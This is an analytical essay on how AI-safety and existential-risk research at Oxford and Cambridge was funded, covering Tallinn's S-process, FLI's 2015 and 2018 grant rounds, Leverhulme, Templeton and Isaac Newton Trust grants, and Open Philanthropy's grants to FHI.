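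Tallinn picks the recommenders, partly at random, from people he considers suitable. They read the applications and declare conflicts of interest. Each then states how much good the next dollar would do for each applicant, given how much the applicant has already received. Economists call this a marginal utility function. In late 2021 a recommender set it with three numbers: the value of the first dollar, the amount beyond which more money would be useless, and the shape of the curve in between. Recommenders could also put a value on saving the money for a later round.

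The recommenders meet several times to argue about the applicants, and revise their numbers as they go. Meanwhile, each donor decides how much to rely on each recommender. In the second half of 2021, the recommender the donors trusted most directed roughly twice as much money as the one they trusted least. The software then goes through the recommenders in turn, each time assigning $1,000 of a recommender's share to the applicant that recommender thinks would benefit most from it, given everything assigned so far, until the money runs out.

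Suppose a donor has $100,000 and asks two recommenders, Ana and Ben, about an AI group and a pandemic group. Ana scores the first dollar to the AI group at 10 and to the pandemic group at 5. Ben's scores are 2 and 8. Both think either group would run out of uses for money at $100,000, so every score falls in a straight line to zero at that amount. The donor trusts Ana and Ben equally and lets each direct $50,000.

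Ana gives her first $1,000 to the AI group, which lowers her score for its next dollar from 10 to 9.9. Ben gives his to the pandemic group, which lowers his score for its next dollar from 8 to 7.92. After fifty turns each, both groups have $50,000. Ana now scores the next dollar at 5 for the AI group and 2.5 for the pandemic group, while Ben scores it at 1 for the AI group and 4 for the pandemic group, so neither has ever had a reason to switch.

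| Who decides | AI group | Pandemic group |
|---|---|---|
| Ana alone | $67,000 | $33,000 |
| Ben alone | $20,000 | $80,000 |
| S-process, equal trust | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| S-process, Ana directs $60,000 | $60,000 | $40,000 |

If Ana were the donor and decided alone, she would give the pandemic group $33,000, because at that point another dollar would do as much good there as at the AI group. In the S-process she gives it nothing, because Ben is already funding it. Each recommender can therefore concentrate on a favourite group.

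Ben also has no veto. If he thought the AI group worthless, it would still receive $50,000. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) describes the system as deliberately favouring applicants that at least one recommender is excited about over those that everyone finds acceptable. This should help unusual research that a committee needing agreement might reject, but it also makes one recommender's mistake more likely to be funded.

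The donor can shift the result by letting one recommender direct more of the money, but only up to a point. Once Ana directs about $67,000, she starts to fund the pandemic group herself, and increasing her share further doesn't change the result.

One weakness of the system is that it rewards applicants for asking for more. If the AI group persuaded Ana that it could use $200,000, her score for it would fall half as fast, and if she decided alone she would now give it the entire $100,000, even though its work would be no better. Recommenders can correct for this by changing the shape of the curve, but in practice they did not fully do so.

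The S-process brings in more knowledge than a donor choosing alone would have, and it makes a grant less dependent on one person's taste. It does much less to limit the donor's power. Tallinn chose the recommenders and decided how much to trust them, and his published priorities guided their work. He also does not have to follow their recommendations. Donors can make grants that the process did not endorse, and by 2024 the software also let him adjust the final amounts.

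The process increased the amount of money that went out. The fund recommended $9.6 million of grants in the second half of 2021. Any one of the recommenders, directing all of that money alone, would have handed back a substantial part of it because they did not see enough good uses for it, but together they found uses for nearly all of it.

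## The Future of Life Institute's 2015 grant competition

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) brought 79 people to Puerto Rico for three days of talks about the future of AI. Tallinn paid for the whole event, and CSER helped organise it. It probably cost him less than $150,000. According to FLI's *2015 Annual Report* (2016), FLI spent $2.9 million that year, of which 5% went on conferences, mostly the Puerto Rico one. The competition that grew out of the meeting awarded about $2 million to researchers in Oxford and Cambridge, more than Tallinn himself is known to have given FHI and CSER by 2022.

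The conference produced a list of research priorities and an open letter calling for work on how to keep AI robust and beneficial. More than 8,600 people eventually signed the letter. Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, attended the conference and pledged $10 million for such research. He said he was persuaded by seeing so many leading AI researchers agree that safety mattered. Musk was already an adviser to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), which announced his gift on 15 January in *CSER advisor Elon Musk funds $10M research programme* (2015).

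### From 300 applicants to 37 awards

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) called for proposals the same month, offering about $6 million of Musk's money for work lasting up to three years. Its *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* invited small teams to apply for project grants of roughly $100,000 to $500,000, and universities to apply for $500,000 to $2 million to set up a centre on AI policy and forecasting. FLI told applicants that a good candidate for its money would generally be a poor candidate for the US government's research funders, and vice versa. It was deliberately targeting the funding gap that had made FHI so hard to fund in 2005.

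Applicants first sent a summary of a few hundred words, due on 1 March. FLI's reviewers then invited some of them to submit a full proposal of up to 15 pages, or 20 for a centre, by 17 May. Outside experts assessed the proposals, and a panel met in late June to rank them and adjust the budgets. FLI then recommended the winners to a donor-advised fund, an account at a charity that pays out grants on a donor's advice.

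Open Philanthropy had followed the competition from the start. According to GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015), Open Philanthropy's programme officer Howie Lempel read the first-round applications with Dario Amodei, an AI researcher who advised the funder and later co-founded Anthropic. They concluded that $6 million would leave promising proposals without money. In about May, Open Philanthropy told FLI to expect at least $1 million, and it settled on $1,186,000 after the panel met. GiveWell, a charity evaluator, had helped to create Open Philanthropy and published the account on its behalf.

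The prospect of this money gave Open Philanthropy some say over who won. Amodei joined the review panel and argued for advancing 11 proposals to the second round. Ten advanced, and four received grants. Open Philanthropy later wrote that these proposals would probably not have got that far without him.

FLI announced 37 awards on 1 July. About 12% of the nearly 300 applicants succeeded, and their awards came to 6% of the $105 million that all applicants had requested. FLI has given the total awarded as both $7.1 million and $6.5 million. The awards listed in its annual report add up to $6.7 million, which is probably the best figure for what it recommended at the time.

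### The Oxford and Cambridge awards

| Lead researcher | Institution | Subject | Award |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nick Bostrom | Oxford, jointly with Cambridge | A research centre on AI strategy and policy | $1,500,000 |
| Owain Evans | Oxford | Inferring human values from people's choices | $227,212 |
| Michael Wooldridge | Oxford | A code of ethics for AI research | $125,000 |
| Owen Cotton-Barratt | Centre for Effective Altruism, Oxford | Which AI safety work to fund, given uncertainty about when advanced AI will arrive | $119,670 |
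| Adrian Weller | Cambridge | AI agents that police other AI agents | $50,000 |
| Ramana Kumar | Cambridge | Software for agents that reason about modifying themselves | $36,750 |
| Total | | | $2,058,632 |

These six awards made up 31% of the money. The Centre for Effective Altruism, which received Cotton-Barratt's award, is a charity and not part of the university, but the Oxford Martin School's *£1 million grant for research into long-term impacts of artificial intelligence* (2015) counts the award as FHI's. Adding it to Evans's award and the joint centre's gives $1.85 million, which must be the source of the $1.8 million usually credited to FHI. That figure overstates what FHI had to spend, because it includes whatever Cambridge received for the centre.

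Evans's project sought algorithms that could infer people's real preferences from their behavior, even when they make mistakes. Existing methods assumed that people always choose the best way to get what they want, so someone who procrastinates would appear to prefer not doing the work.

Kumar's project was more abstract. An AI system that modifies itself safely needs some assurance that the new version will be safe. One approach is to have it prove this, but Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows that a consistent, sufficiently strong proof system cannot prove its own consistency. A system therefore has trouble proving the safety of a successor that reasons the same way. Other researchers had found partial theoretical solutions, and Kumar proposed to build simple working versions of them.

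Cambridge's own two awards were small. A researcher cost FHI £55,000 a year in 2014, before travel and administrative support. At that rate, Kumar's award would have paid for about five months of work and Weller's for about seven.

### The Strategic AI Research Centre

The competition's largest award went to the Strategic AI Research Centre, which was to work out what governments and companies should do about AI that might one day exceed human abilities. The University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) valued the grant at £1 million. At £77,000 a year for a researcher with proper support, that would pay for four people for a little over three years. Bostrom directed the centre while also directing FHI, as he had done with the Programme on the Impacts of Future Technology.

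Revathi Kumar of FLI (not the Cambridge researcher) lists the centre's early output in *AI Researcher Nick Bostrom* (2016). Bostrom wrote about the strategic effects of openness in AI development, and the philosopher Toby Ord drafted a paper on what the development of the atomic bomb could teach people working on AI. Stuart Armstrong of FHI co-wrote a paper on how to build AI systems that people can safely interrupt. The subject was technical for a policy centre, and the paper attracted hundreds of news articles.

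The centre also held two workshops in 2016. FHI ran one in May with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky's organisation in California, on AI strategy and technical ways of controlling AI. The other, with CSER, covered international governance, surveillance and how to classify risks. Participants spent one session with Open Philanthropy thinking of projects for large donors to fund, and in another they looked for weaknesses in their own research agenda.

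The centre's most lasting result was probably a research group on the politics of AI, which Carrick Flynn was setting up in 2016 with Allan Dafoe, a political scientist at Yale. The group became the Governance of AI Program, co-directed by Bostrom and Dafoe, and by 2018 it was the main research programme to come out of the centre. Its researchers studied China's AI strategy and how governments might work with AI companies.

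Neither FLI nor the universities announced how Oxford and Cambridge would divide the $1.5 million. Oxford probably received most of it. FLI made the award in Bostrom's name, and FHI researchers wrote or co-wrote all three papers. Of the eight continuing projects that Kumar lists, only setting up the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence is clearly Cambridge's, and the Leverhulme Trust was paying for that separately.

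Cambridge's part of the funding may have paid for a researcher. Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015), in *$15 Million Granted by Leverhulme to New AI Research Center*, wrote that CSER would recruit a postdoc in AI policy the following spring, but did not say which grant would pay. CSER grew from one researcher to eight in the year to August 2016 (Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, 2016), but it had won other grants as well, so its growth does little to show how much this funding contributed.

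Accounts also differ on who paid for the centre. Press coverage gave the impression that Open Philanthropy did. A report that the Oxford Martin School reproduces as *Musk aims to save world from evil AI* mentions the $1.5 million centre and, immediately afterwards, "additional funding" from Open Philanthropy. The two universities named Open Philanthropy and Musk together. Open Philanthropy itself describes its grant as letting FLI fund more proposals, and does not tie the money to the centre.

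Open Philanthropy's grant of $1,186,000 was $314,000 less than the centre's award, so it cannot have paid for the whole centre. Open Philanthropy later estimated that about eight of the 37 projects had been below the cut-off before it contributed. If those eight used up the entire grant, they averaged about $148,000 each, so the centre is very unlikely to have been one of them. Musk's money probably paid for the centre and Open Philanthropy's for the last few projects on the list, although FLI announced all the awards as jointly funded.

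### How the rules shaped the bids

FLI capped overhead at 15%, and told applicants that a $250,000 grant should therefore pay for as much research as a significantly larger one from the US government. But a university had to accept the cap, and some applicants did not know whether they were supposed to negotiate this with their institution. FLI offered to put them in touch with organisations that could administer a grant in the university's place. The cap was probably less of an obstacle for FHI, because Oxford usually waived full costing for its philanthropic posts.

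After the first round, FLI also emailed applicants urging them to do whatever they could to lower their budgets. It said it expected $250,000 projects to do much better than $500,000 ones, and $100,000 projects to do better still.

The awards were small. Applicants had requested an average of about $350,000, but the 32 project grants averaged $149,000. Eleven were for $100,000 or less, and the largest was $342,727, below the $500,000 that the call for proposals allowed. The small awards do not show that cheaper bids had better odds, because applicants who took the advice would have cut their budgets whether or not it helped them. Open Philanthropy was surprised that many of the three-year projects had budgets of around $60,000 a year, less than it would have expected one graduate student to cost.

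The most awkward rule came with Musk's gift. FLI had to pay out his $6 million evenly, at $2 million a year for three years. Applicants could propose projects of one, two or three years, and they usually wanted the same amount each year. Suppose FLI had given $0.5 million of the first year's money to one-year projects:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk's money available | $2.0m | $2.0m | $2.0m | $6.0m |
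| One-year projects | $0.5m | – | – | $0.5m |
| Three-year projects | $1.5m | $1.5m | $1.5m | $4.5m |
| Left over | – | $0.5m | $0.5m | $1.0m |

The leftover $1 million could not fund another three-year project, because no money remained for the first year. Every dollar FLI spent on a one-year project left two dollars unused later. This was a problem for the exploratory work that a new field needs, such as Weller's project at Cambridge, which was planned for one year.

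Open Philanthropy's money did not have this restriction. In the example, if it had paid the $0.5 million for the one-year projects, FLI could have put all of Musk's $6 million into three-year ones. Total spending would have risen from $5 million to $6.5 million, and that $1.5 million increase is three times what Open Philanthropy would have contributed. The real gain was probably smaller, since Lempel also reworked the budgets of about ten projects, stretching some over more years so that Musk's money could pay for them.

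FLI issued its multi-year awards as a series of one-year grants, again because of how it received the money. Grant recipients told Open Philanthropy that this made it harder to plan research and hiring and to get their universities' approval. Cambridge's rules on gifts paid in instalments illustrate these difficulties.

### Open Philanthropy's criticisms

Open Philanthropy was happy with the competition overall and thought the panel had chosen well. FLI's staff read Open Philanthropy's account before publication, so its criticisms may be gently worded.

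Open Philanthropy's main complaint was about FLI's candour. FLI was helping Open Philanthropy judge the proposals while also asking it for money, so FLI had a reason to make them sound good. Before the second round, FLI gave it an estimate of the number of high-quality proposals, based on asking the reviewers. When Open Philanthropy read the proposals, it found significantly fewer very strong ones than the estimate had implied.

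Open Philanthropy also thought that FLI had rushed the process and consulted too few people with experience running competitions in AI. Some applicants could not tell what kinds of research were eligible. Several considered withdrawing because the proposal was long and the grant modest, and some strong applicants from leading institutions did drop out between rounds. Open Philanthropy suspected that this was partly why the winners included relatively little work on deep learning, the technique behind most of the recent progress in AI. In hindsight, this shortage was the most serious drawback of pushing budgets down. FLI relied entirely on volunteers, which kept its expenses low but seemed risky for a project that attracted so much press. Open Philanthropy blamed itself for a misunderstanding over the public announcement.

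In its review eighteen months into the projects, it raised a more basic worry, that researchers might describe their existing work as AI safety and carry on as before. It also thought that eight grants had gone to people or organisations in the effective altruism movement, some with personal ties to its staff, who might well have done similar work without the grants. It probably would not have funded the six policy and strategy projects itself. Of the eight projects that its money had probably made possible, six had gone fairly well and two had made less progress than expected. Lempel believed that taking part had been worth the money but was less sure that it had been worth his time.

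### The 2018 round

FLI had set aside the other $4 million of Musk's pledge for whatever areas looked most promising. In December 2017 it opened a second competition, on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the full range of human abilities. According to FLI's *2018 Annual Report* (2019), 181 teams asked for $47 million, and FLI awarded $2 million to ten of them. The success rate was under 6%, about half that of 2015.

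*$2 Million Donated to Keep Artificial General Intelligence Beneficial and Robust* (Conn, 2018) lists one award to each university. Evans received $225,000 at Oxford to study factored cognition, which breaks a hard question into small parts that people can answer separately. José Hernández-Orallo received $220,000 at Cambridge to study the forms that general AI might take and the risks of each. Together they received 22% of the $2 million.

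Another $276,000 went to Dafoe for the Governance of AI Program. Conn lists Dafoe under Yale, but he was running the programme with Bostrom, so counting the award as American understates how much of the round supported FHI's work. Including it raises the share to 36%. The two rounds together account for at most $8 million of the $10 million Musk pledged.

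## Leverhulme, Templeton and Isaac Newton Trust grants at Cambridge

In December 2015, five months after FLI announced its awards, the Leverhulme Trust gave the University of Cambridge £10 million (about $15 million) for an AI research centre. The grant was ten times the largest award in FLI's competition and more than twice what the Martin School, Amlin and private donors had given FHI in its first decade. The trust, which had no particular interest in AI, had invited proposals for new research centres on almost any subject and chose four, including one written at CSER.

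The Leverhulme Trust dates from 1925, when the soap manufacturer Viscount Leverhulme died and left some of his shares in Lever Brothers, now part of Unilever, partly to fund research and education. According to its *Trustees’ Annual Report and Financial Statements 2020* (2020), the trust awarded £92 million in grants that year and had funds worth £3.5 billion at year-end. CFI's £1 million a year was therefore about 1% of the trust's giving.

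Bostrom had to interest one donor and a fundraising office, whereas an academic who wants Leverhulme money submits a proposal, and the trustees decide after considering other academics' reviews. In 2020, about 17% to 41% of applications succeeded, depending on the scheme. FLI's competition also used written proposals and outside experts, but its donors had already decided to pay for AI safety research. At the Leverhulme Trust, a proposal about AI competes with proposals on any subject except medicine, which the trust leaves to other funders.

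Recipients of longer grants report every year and again at the end, and the trust grades the reports. The grant ends on a fixed date, and the holder usually has to compete for another one. A private donor who likes the work can simply give again, as Tallinn did.

The Leverhulme Trust's criteria are also some evidence against Sandberg's account of academic funders as cautious. The trust says it particularly welcomes proposals that take appropriate risks, cross disciplines and depart from established ways of working. By 2015, then, at least one large academic funder was asking for roughly what CSER offered, although its reviewers may be more conservative than its criteria, and it also judges whether the researchers are suitable.

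### The research-centre scheme

The Leverhulme Trust held its first competition for research centres in 2015. The scheme funds research that could establish or reshape a significant field. *Restricted Call*, a summary of the scheme by Cambridge's data science centre, C2D3, describes awards of up to £1 million a year for five to ten years. Each centre needs a named director, and the trust expects the social sciences and humanities to have a real part in the work. A new centre should not duplicate existing work on a comparable scale.

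The trust's money comes with substantial costs for the university. The Leverhulme Trust (2025) says in guidance for another of its schemes that it does not pay any overhead, and the same rule very probably applies to its centres. Ó hÉigeartaigh expected CFI to create about ten postdoctoral posts. At Cambridge's 2019 rates, employing ten researchers for ten years would cost £4.5 million, and their overhead would add £6.6 million. The government's fund for charity-sponsored research would cover some of the overhead for posts in England, and the universities would have to pay the rest. As with the earlier example of a capped gift, average rates probably overstate what the extra researchers cost.

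The University of Glasgow's *Leverhulme Research Centres Briefing* (2026), written for academics planning a bid, lists further costs based on previous rounds. The trust will pay for someone to cover some of the director's teaching, up to a third of a full-time post for three years. The director has to run the centre for ten years, so the university bears the cost of the rest of the director's time. Other academics on the project get no teaching replacement. Successful bids have also included university-funded PhD studentships, and Glasgow suggests one for every £1 million of funding, or ten for a £10 million centre.

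Glasgow requires its departments to accept a loss of at least 10% before they can bid for a Leverhulme centre. A university that agrees to this must want the centre fairly badly, and Oxford did not always want FHI that much. Private gifts can fund a research group that its host department merely tolerates, but a Leverhulme bid is unlikely to be submitted without the university's support.

In its descriptions of the scheme, the trust sets a maximum term and does not mention renewal. The rule against duplication would also be awkward for an existing centre seeking a second grant, since the centre would have to propose something new.

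### From CSER's proposal to CFI

The trust asked for "bold, disruptive thinking" in its call for proposals. CSER developed its bid with CRASSH, the humanities centre that hosted it. Price said that a proposal combining four universities and many disciplines would have been impossible without CRASSH.

The money was for a new centre, CFI, rather than for CSER itself. CSER's *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence* (2015) announced that CFI would be a stand-alone centre but would collaborate extensively with CSER. Price became CFI's director, and Zoubin Ghahramani, a Cambridge professor who worked on machine learning, became its deputy director. CFI had branches under Bostrom at Oxford, Murray Shanahan at Imperial College London and Stuart Russell at the University of California, Berkeley. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that the first priority was to hire an executive director, who would start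 in October 2016, and that most research posts would probably begin the following April.

The announcements do not give each university's share of the £10 million. Cambridge probably received the most, since it led the bid and housed the centre. Ó hÉigeartaigh expected the ten posts to be spread across Cambridge, Oxford, Imperial, Berkeley and elsewhere. Bostrom said in the Oxford Martin School's *£10 million grant for research into impacts of machine intelligence* (2015) that the money would let FHI significantly expand its research. If Oxford had three of the ten posts, their salaries would have been about £135,000 a year, nearly a fifth of FHI's 2014 budget. This is only a rough guess, but it suggests that an account of FHI's funding should include Leverhulme.

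CFI's backers described its purpose slightly differently to different readers. In his introduction on FLI's website, which opens by recommending a guide to careers in AI risk research, Ó hÉigeartaigh says that the long-term safe and beneficial development of AI would be at the centre's core. He says CFI would have a broader remit than CSER's work on catastrophic AI risk and superintelligence, and would include nearer problems such as autonomous weapons. The University of Cambridge's press release (2015) puts less emphasis on safety and describes a centre for studying the "opportunities and challenges" of AI in both the short and long term. There, Ó hÉigeartaigh draws a gentler contrast with CSER, saying that CFI would build on its work on the risks of advanced AI and set those risks in a broader context. The university was still open about the extreme risks, since the release quotes Stephen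 Hawking's view that human-level AI would probably be either the best or the worst thing ever to happen to humanity.

The research programme was also broad in practice. In *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence*, Price listed ten projects, most of which involved more than one institution and employed at least one postdoc. They included work on aligning AI with human values, making machine learning fair and understandable, AI and democracy, and the stories people tell about AI. Only the alignment work is obviously about catastrophic risk, though research on understandable AI could help with it.

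The trust left the subject to the applicants, so it did not dictate this breadth. But it wanted research that would interest people in other disciplines, and reviewers from history or politics would have been harder to persuade to support a centre devoted entirely to superintelligence. The applicants also had their own reasons. Ó hÉigeartaigh hoped that ten years of funding would make the field one in which talented people could expect lasting careers, and Price saw the projects as a way to draw researchers from many subjects into the centre's community. It is hard for an outsider to tell how much the applicants broadened the remit out of conviction rather than to win the grant.

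CFI also raised money for individual projects. According to the University of Cambridge Faculty of English, the Templeton World Charity Foundation made a major grant for CFI's Global AI Narratives project, on how different cultures imagine AI. The foundation was already one of CSER's most important funders.

### Templeton's two grants to CSER

The Templeton World Charity Foundation is one of three charities created by the investor John Templeton, who died in 2008. It gave CSER $2,744,668 (about £1.8 million at the exchange rate when the project started) for Managing Extreme Technological Risk, which ran from October 2015 to September 2018. In December 2019 the foundation began a second three-year grant, of $1,606,435 (about £1.2 million), for A Science of Global Risk. The two grants totalled $4.35 million, nearly nine times Tallinn's known gifts to CSER by 2022.

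The first grant began a month after CSER's first postdocs arrived. At FHI's 2014 figure of £77,000 a year per researcher, £1.8 million would pay for nearly eight people for three years. CSER had eight researchers by August 2016, but it also had other grants by then, so the match is partly a coincidence. Still, Templeton's money probably turned CSER from a plan and a series of lectures into a working research centre.

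The Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Managing Extreme Technological Risk* describes the project, clearly in the applicants' own voice. It starts with the familiar dangers of asteroid impacts and nuclear war, then argues that new technologies could give very few people the power to do catastrophic harm, and that with AI, humans might lose control of that power altogether. Scientists had paid these risks little serious attention, so their size was hard to assess. CSER would begin with a rough model of what studying and managing them required, test parts of it, and use the successes and failures to improve it. The applicants hoped to reduce the chance that humanity would be "wiped out by its own technological success".

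This states CSER's founding concern directly, with "extreme technological risk" in place of "existential risk". The new term left out natural disasters, which had never been the founders' main worry, and sounded a little more like an engineering subject.

By 2019 the definition of risk was much wider. The Templeton World Charity Foundation's *A Science of Global Risk* defines global risks as those whose effects cannot be contained within one region or industry, such as pandemics, biodiversity loss and the malicious use of AI. This includes a pandemic that reaches every country but kills only a small fraction of the world's population. Covid-19 appeared in the month the grant began. The description still includes the question of whether a science of global risk could protect humanity's long-term future, but it does not mention extinction, and it presents AI as dangerous because of the people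 using it.

For the second project, led by Rees, CSER described the first as a successful pilot. It now promised forecasting tools and models of how risks are connected, practical policy proposals, and a larger community of people in government, industry and universities who would use the research. The planned output included papers, policy reports and two books. The language may have changed partly because CSER had hired people who worked on biodiversity and climate. Funders that have paid for a pilot also tend to want usable results from the next project.

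The foundation files both grants under "Other Charitable Purposes", which suggests existential risk was not one of its central interests. The second grant was also about a third smaller in sterling and started fourteen months after the first ended, so CSER needed other money to keep its researchers during the gap.

### The Isaac Newton Trust and its matching condition

The Isaac Newton Trust is a charity that passes donations from Trinity College, one of Cambridge's richest colleges, to research and education elsewhere in the university. At its March 2018 meeting, the Trust awarded CSER £668,145 over five years towards salaries (Isaac Newton Trust, 2018). The next largest grant listed for that meeting was £100,000.

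CSER applied to the Isaac Newton Trust at a good time. In 2015 the trustees had decided they were holding too much unspent income, and they began making larger grants, of up to £1 million over five years, for projects of strategic value to the university. Applicants had to submit bids through the head of a School or a pro-vice-chancellor, which gave the university some say over which bids went forward. According to the Trust's *Annual Report* for 2017–18, nine applicants responded to the November 2017 call, and the seven who reached the second round all received at least part of what they requested.

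The trust was independent of CSER and consults referees from inside and outside the university, but its trustees are mostly senior Cambridge academics, and they knew whom they were funding. Price was a fellow of Trinity. Rees had been Master of the college until 2012, and the Master was automatically a trustee at the time. The trust had also given CRASSH £2.5 million between 2000 and 2010, before CRASSH helped write the Leverhulme proposal.

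In most cases the trust requires recipients to find matching funds, usually from outside the university. If they fail, they may never take up the award, and the trust keeps its money. This gives a centre a deadline and a good argument for donors, whose gifts help release money already on offer. CSER could combine several smaller gifts to make its match, whereas James Martin's matching pledge had required a single donor with at least $1 million.

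The trust described its grant as partial support for three research associates, but it comes to about £44,500 per researcher per year, almost the £45,000 that Cambridge used for a researcher in its 2019 sample project. So either CSER's researchers were more senior than the one in the sample, or the matching funds mainly paid for other things, such as travel, administration and additional posts. CSER did not publish the size of the match.

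It did thank its donors by name. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Rhodes, in *Fundraising Success*, announced that the grant, the matching funds, and other new and renewed grants would support CSER's research from 2019 to 2024. Besides the Isaac Newton Trust, they listed:

- the Hauser-Raspe Foundation, the charity of the Cambridge technology entrepreneur Hermann Hauser and his wife, Pamela Raspe
- Ahren Innovation Capital, a Cambridge investment firm
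- the Grantham Foundation for the Protection of the Environment
- the Blavatnik Family Foundation
- Luke Ding, an individual donor
- the Templeton World Charity Foundation
- FLI's fund
- the Survival and Flourishing Fund
- BERI

The list does not separate the donors who provided the match from those who made other grants, and it gives no amounts. It has fewer independent sources than names, because FLI, BERI and the Survival and Flourishing Fund all had close ties to Tallinn. But CSER had found several donors with no obvious connection to him, including one that cared mainly about the environment.

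Ó hÉigeartaigh and Catherine Rhodes said the funding marked the end of CSER's time as a "start-up". Rhodes became executive director and led a new collaboration on biological security with St Catharine's College. Ó hÉigeartaigh became co-director and ran a joint AI programme with CFI.

| Grant | Recipient | Term | Amount | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leverhulme Trust | CFI and its partners | Ten years from 2016 | £10 million | £1 million |
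| Templeton, Managing Extreme Technological Risk | CSER | October 2015 – September 2018 | $2,744,668 (about £1.8 million) | about £600,000 |
| Templeton, A Science of Global Risk | CSER | December 2019 – November 2022 | $1,606,435 (about £1.2 million) | about £410,000 |
| Isaac Newton Trust | CSER | 2019–2024 | £668,145 | £134,000 |

CSER's three grants add up to about £3.7 million. The proposal its staff wrote for CFI raised nearly three times as much.

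A second grant of this size from the Isaac Newton Trust would have been difficult to get. The trust's *Annual Report* for 2018–19 says that its investments had fallen until they only just covered its existing commitments. Its income was about £2 million a year, so CSER's award had used up a third of one year's total.

### When the Leverhulme term ran out

CFI opened in October 2016, so a ten-year grant would have ended in about October 2026. The centre has survived at least to the end of its original funding term. The Institute for Technology and Humanity, launched in November 2023 as a shared home for CFI, CSER and the Centre for Human-Inspired AI, still lists all three as its research centres. In July 2026 the institute reported that members of CFI had taken part in a European Union scientific panel.

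There is no public sign of a second Leverhulme grant. In August 2026 a page from Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy still described CFI as funded by the original £10 million. Some of that money may last beyond the tenth year, because the first researchers were not expected until April 2017 and centres often spend slowly at the start.

Teaching seems to have become a larger part of how Cambridge supports the work. The Institute for Technology and Humanity offers master's degrees and PhDs, and in October 2025 it announced six new faculty members across the three centres, all of whom would teach that year. Its staff list for 2026 includes a university assistant professor at CFI who is also director of admissions. The institute does not say who pays for these posts. Teaching may be the most useful thing CFI gained in its ten years, because students bring in fees every year, which gives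 a university a reason to keep employing people after a research grant ends.

The institute still needs gifts and invites online donations in the University of Cambridge's *The Institute for Technology and Humanity*. CSER has also gone back to an early funder, the Future of Life Institute (FLI), to pay for its leadership. FLI's *University of Cambridge* describes a $1 million grant. According to that account, FLI's support paid for a full five-year post for CSER's director, Matthew Connelly, who started in July 2023, and CSER could not have recruited him otherwise.

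The Leverhulme Trust has continued to fund new centres. In March 2025 it chose three, on living in space, slavery in war, and the interactions between human life and AI, according to its *Trustees’ Annual Report and Financial Statements 2024* (2024). In July 2025 the trust added £100 million to its usual giving to mark its centenary, and Times Higher Education's *£100 million investment ‘shows confidence’ in blue-sky research* (2025) reported that some of it would go to research centres.

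The next competition opens in February 2027, and the trust does not plan to restrict the subject. The University of Glasgow's *Leverhulme Centenary Research Centres 2027* says that Glasgow may lead only one bid. If Cambridge faces the same limit, CFI would have to be chosen over any other Cambridge groups that wanted to bid, and then explain to the trust why it should fund another AI centre.

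## Open Philanthropy's grants to the Future of Humanity Institute

Open Philanthropy gave FHI its largest grants without requiring it to win a competition like the Leverhulme Trust's. Its own staff investigated FHI, wrote up the arguments for and against supporting it, and recommended a sum. Between 2016 and 2021, Open Philanthropy committed about $20 million to the institute in seven grants.

| Date | Purpose | Amount |
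|---|---|---|
| September 2016 | Hiring Piers Millett to work on biosecurity | $115,652 |
| March 2017 | General support | $1,995,425 |
| July 2018 | AI, biosecurity and macrostrategy | $12,250,810 |
| February 2020 | Doctoral places | $939,263 |
| May 2020 | Research Scholars Programme | $1,586,224 |
| 2021 | Programmes for early-career researchers | $3,121,861 |
| August 2021 | A survey of economists | $30,000 |
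| Total | | $20,039,235 |

These sums come from Open Philanthropy's own list, which also includes $400,000 for administration, paid through a charity outside the university. The table's 2018 figure is the amount committed, which is smaller than the amount announced. Macrostrategy is FHI's word for working out which considerations matter most to humanity's long-term future.

### How Open Philanthropy chose its grants

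Open Philanthropy worked hard to choose causes and find a programme officer for each, and then relied heavily on that person's judgement. Helen Toner sets out the steps in *Our Grantmaking So Far*. The officer hears of an organisation that needs money, or looks for one, and finds out how much it wants, what it could do with more or less, who else might fund it and what could go wrong. The officer then asks senior colleagues for permission to express "strong interest". This happens early, so that nobody spends weeks preparing the case for a grant Open Philanthropy doesn't want to make. The officer then settles the details, writes up the case and asks senior staff to approve it. Formally, Open Philanthropy only recommends the grant to a donor-advised fund, as FLI did.

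Senior staff at Open Philanthropy used a rule of thumb to check programme officers' grants. If an officer gave away $10 million, they wanted to understand and agree with at least $5 million of it, and to be able to imagine agreeing with another $4 million if they knew more. The officer could give away the last $1 million without persuading them, as long as the grants created no serious risk for Open Philanthropy.

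In 2017 Cari Tuna and Holden Karnofsky, one of Open Philanthropy's founders, gave the final approval. In *Projects, People and Processes*, Karnofsky (2017) argues that relying on trusted people suits a funder that hopes for a few very large successes and accepts many failures. Adding up many reviewers' scores is safer, but he thinks it leaves little room for unusual ideas and encourages applicants to write whatever will get through. He admits that trusted people may choose based on relationships instead of merit.

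By 2019 Open Philanthropy was no longer satisfied with this approach for its largest recipients in the effective altruism movement. It wrote in *Committee for Effective Altruism Support* that it found the right size for each grant hard to judge, and that it thought it was overseeing these organisations less closely than it should, given how much of their funding it provided. It therefore set up a small committee of its own staff and outside advisers. The members read and discussed material from the organisations. Each member then divided a fixed budget among the organisations, with the option of saving some for later, and Open Philanthropy averaged the results. The committee set the sums for FHI's doctoral places and training programmes in 2020 and 2021. Open Philanthropy disbanded it in February 2022.

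Averaging gives each committee member control of an equal share of the budget, so a sceptic could shrink FHI's grant but not block it. The method resembles Tallinn's S-process, except that members don't adjust their choices for what the others are already funding. In the earlier example, the AI group gets $43,500 when Ana's and Ben's separate choices are averaged, compared with $50,000 under the S-process.

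Open Philanthropy also warned that other donors sometimes thought it had investigated these organisations more deeply than it had. A grant from a large and careful funder looks like an endorsement, but by its own account, Open Philanthropy had investigated FHI less thoroughly than its support suggested.

### Sixteen months of reserves

The 2016 grant of £88,922 paid for FHI to hire Millett, a biosecurity specialist. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute — Biosecurity and Pandemic Preparedness* (2017) treats it as an early part of the general support, which came later for logistical reasons. Future of Humanity Institute (2017) reported receiving about £1.7 million from Open Philanthropy in the first quarter of 2017. The general support was £1.62 million, but the two grants together come to £1.71 million, so FHI was probably counting both.

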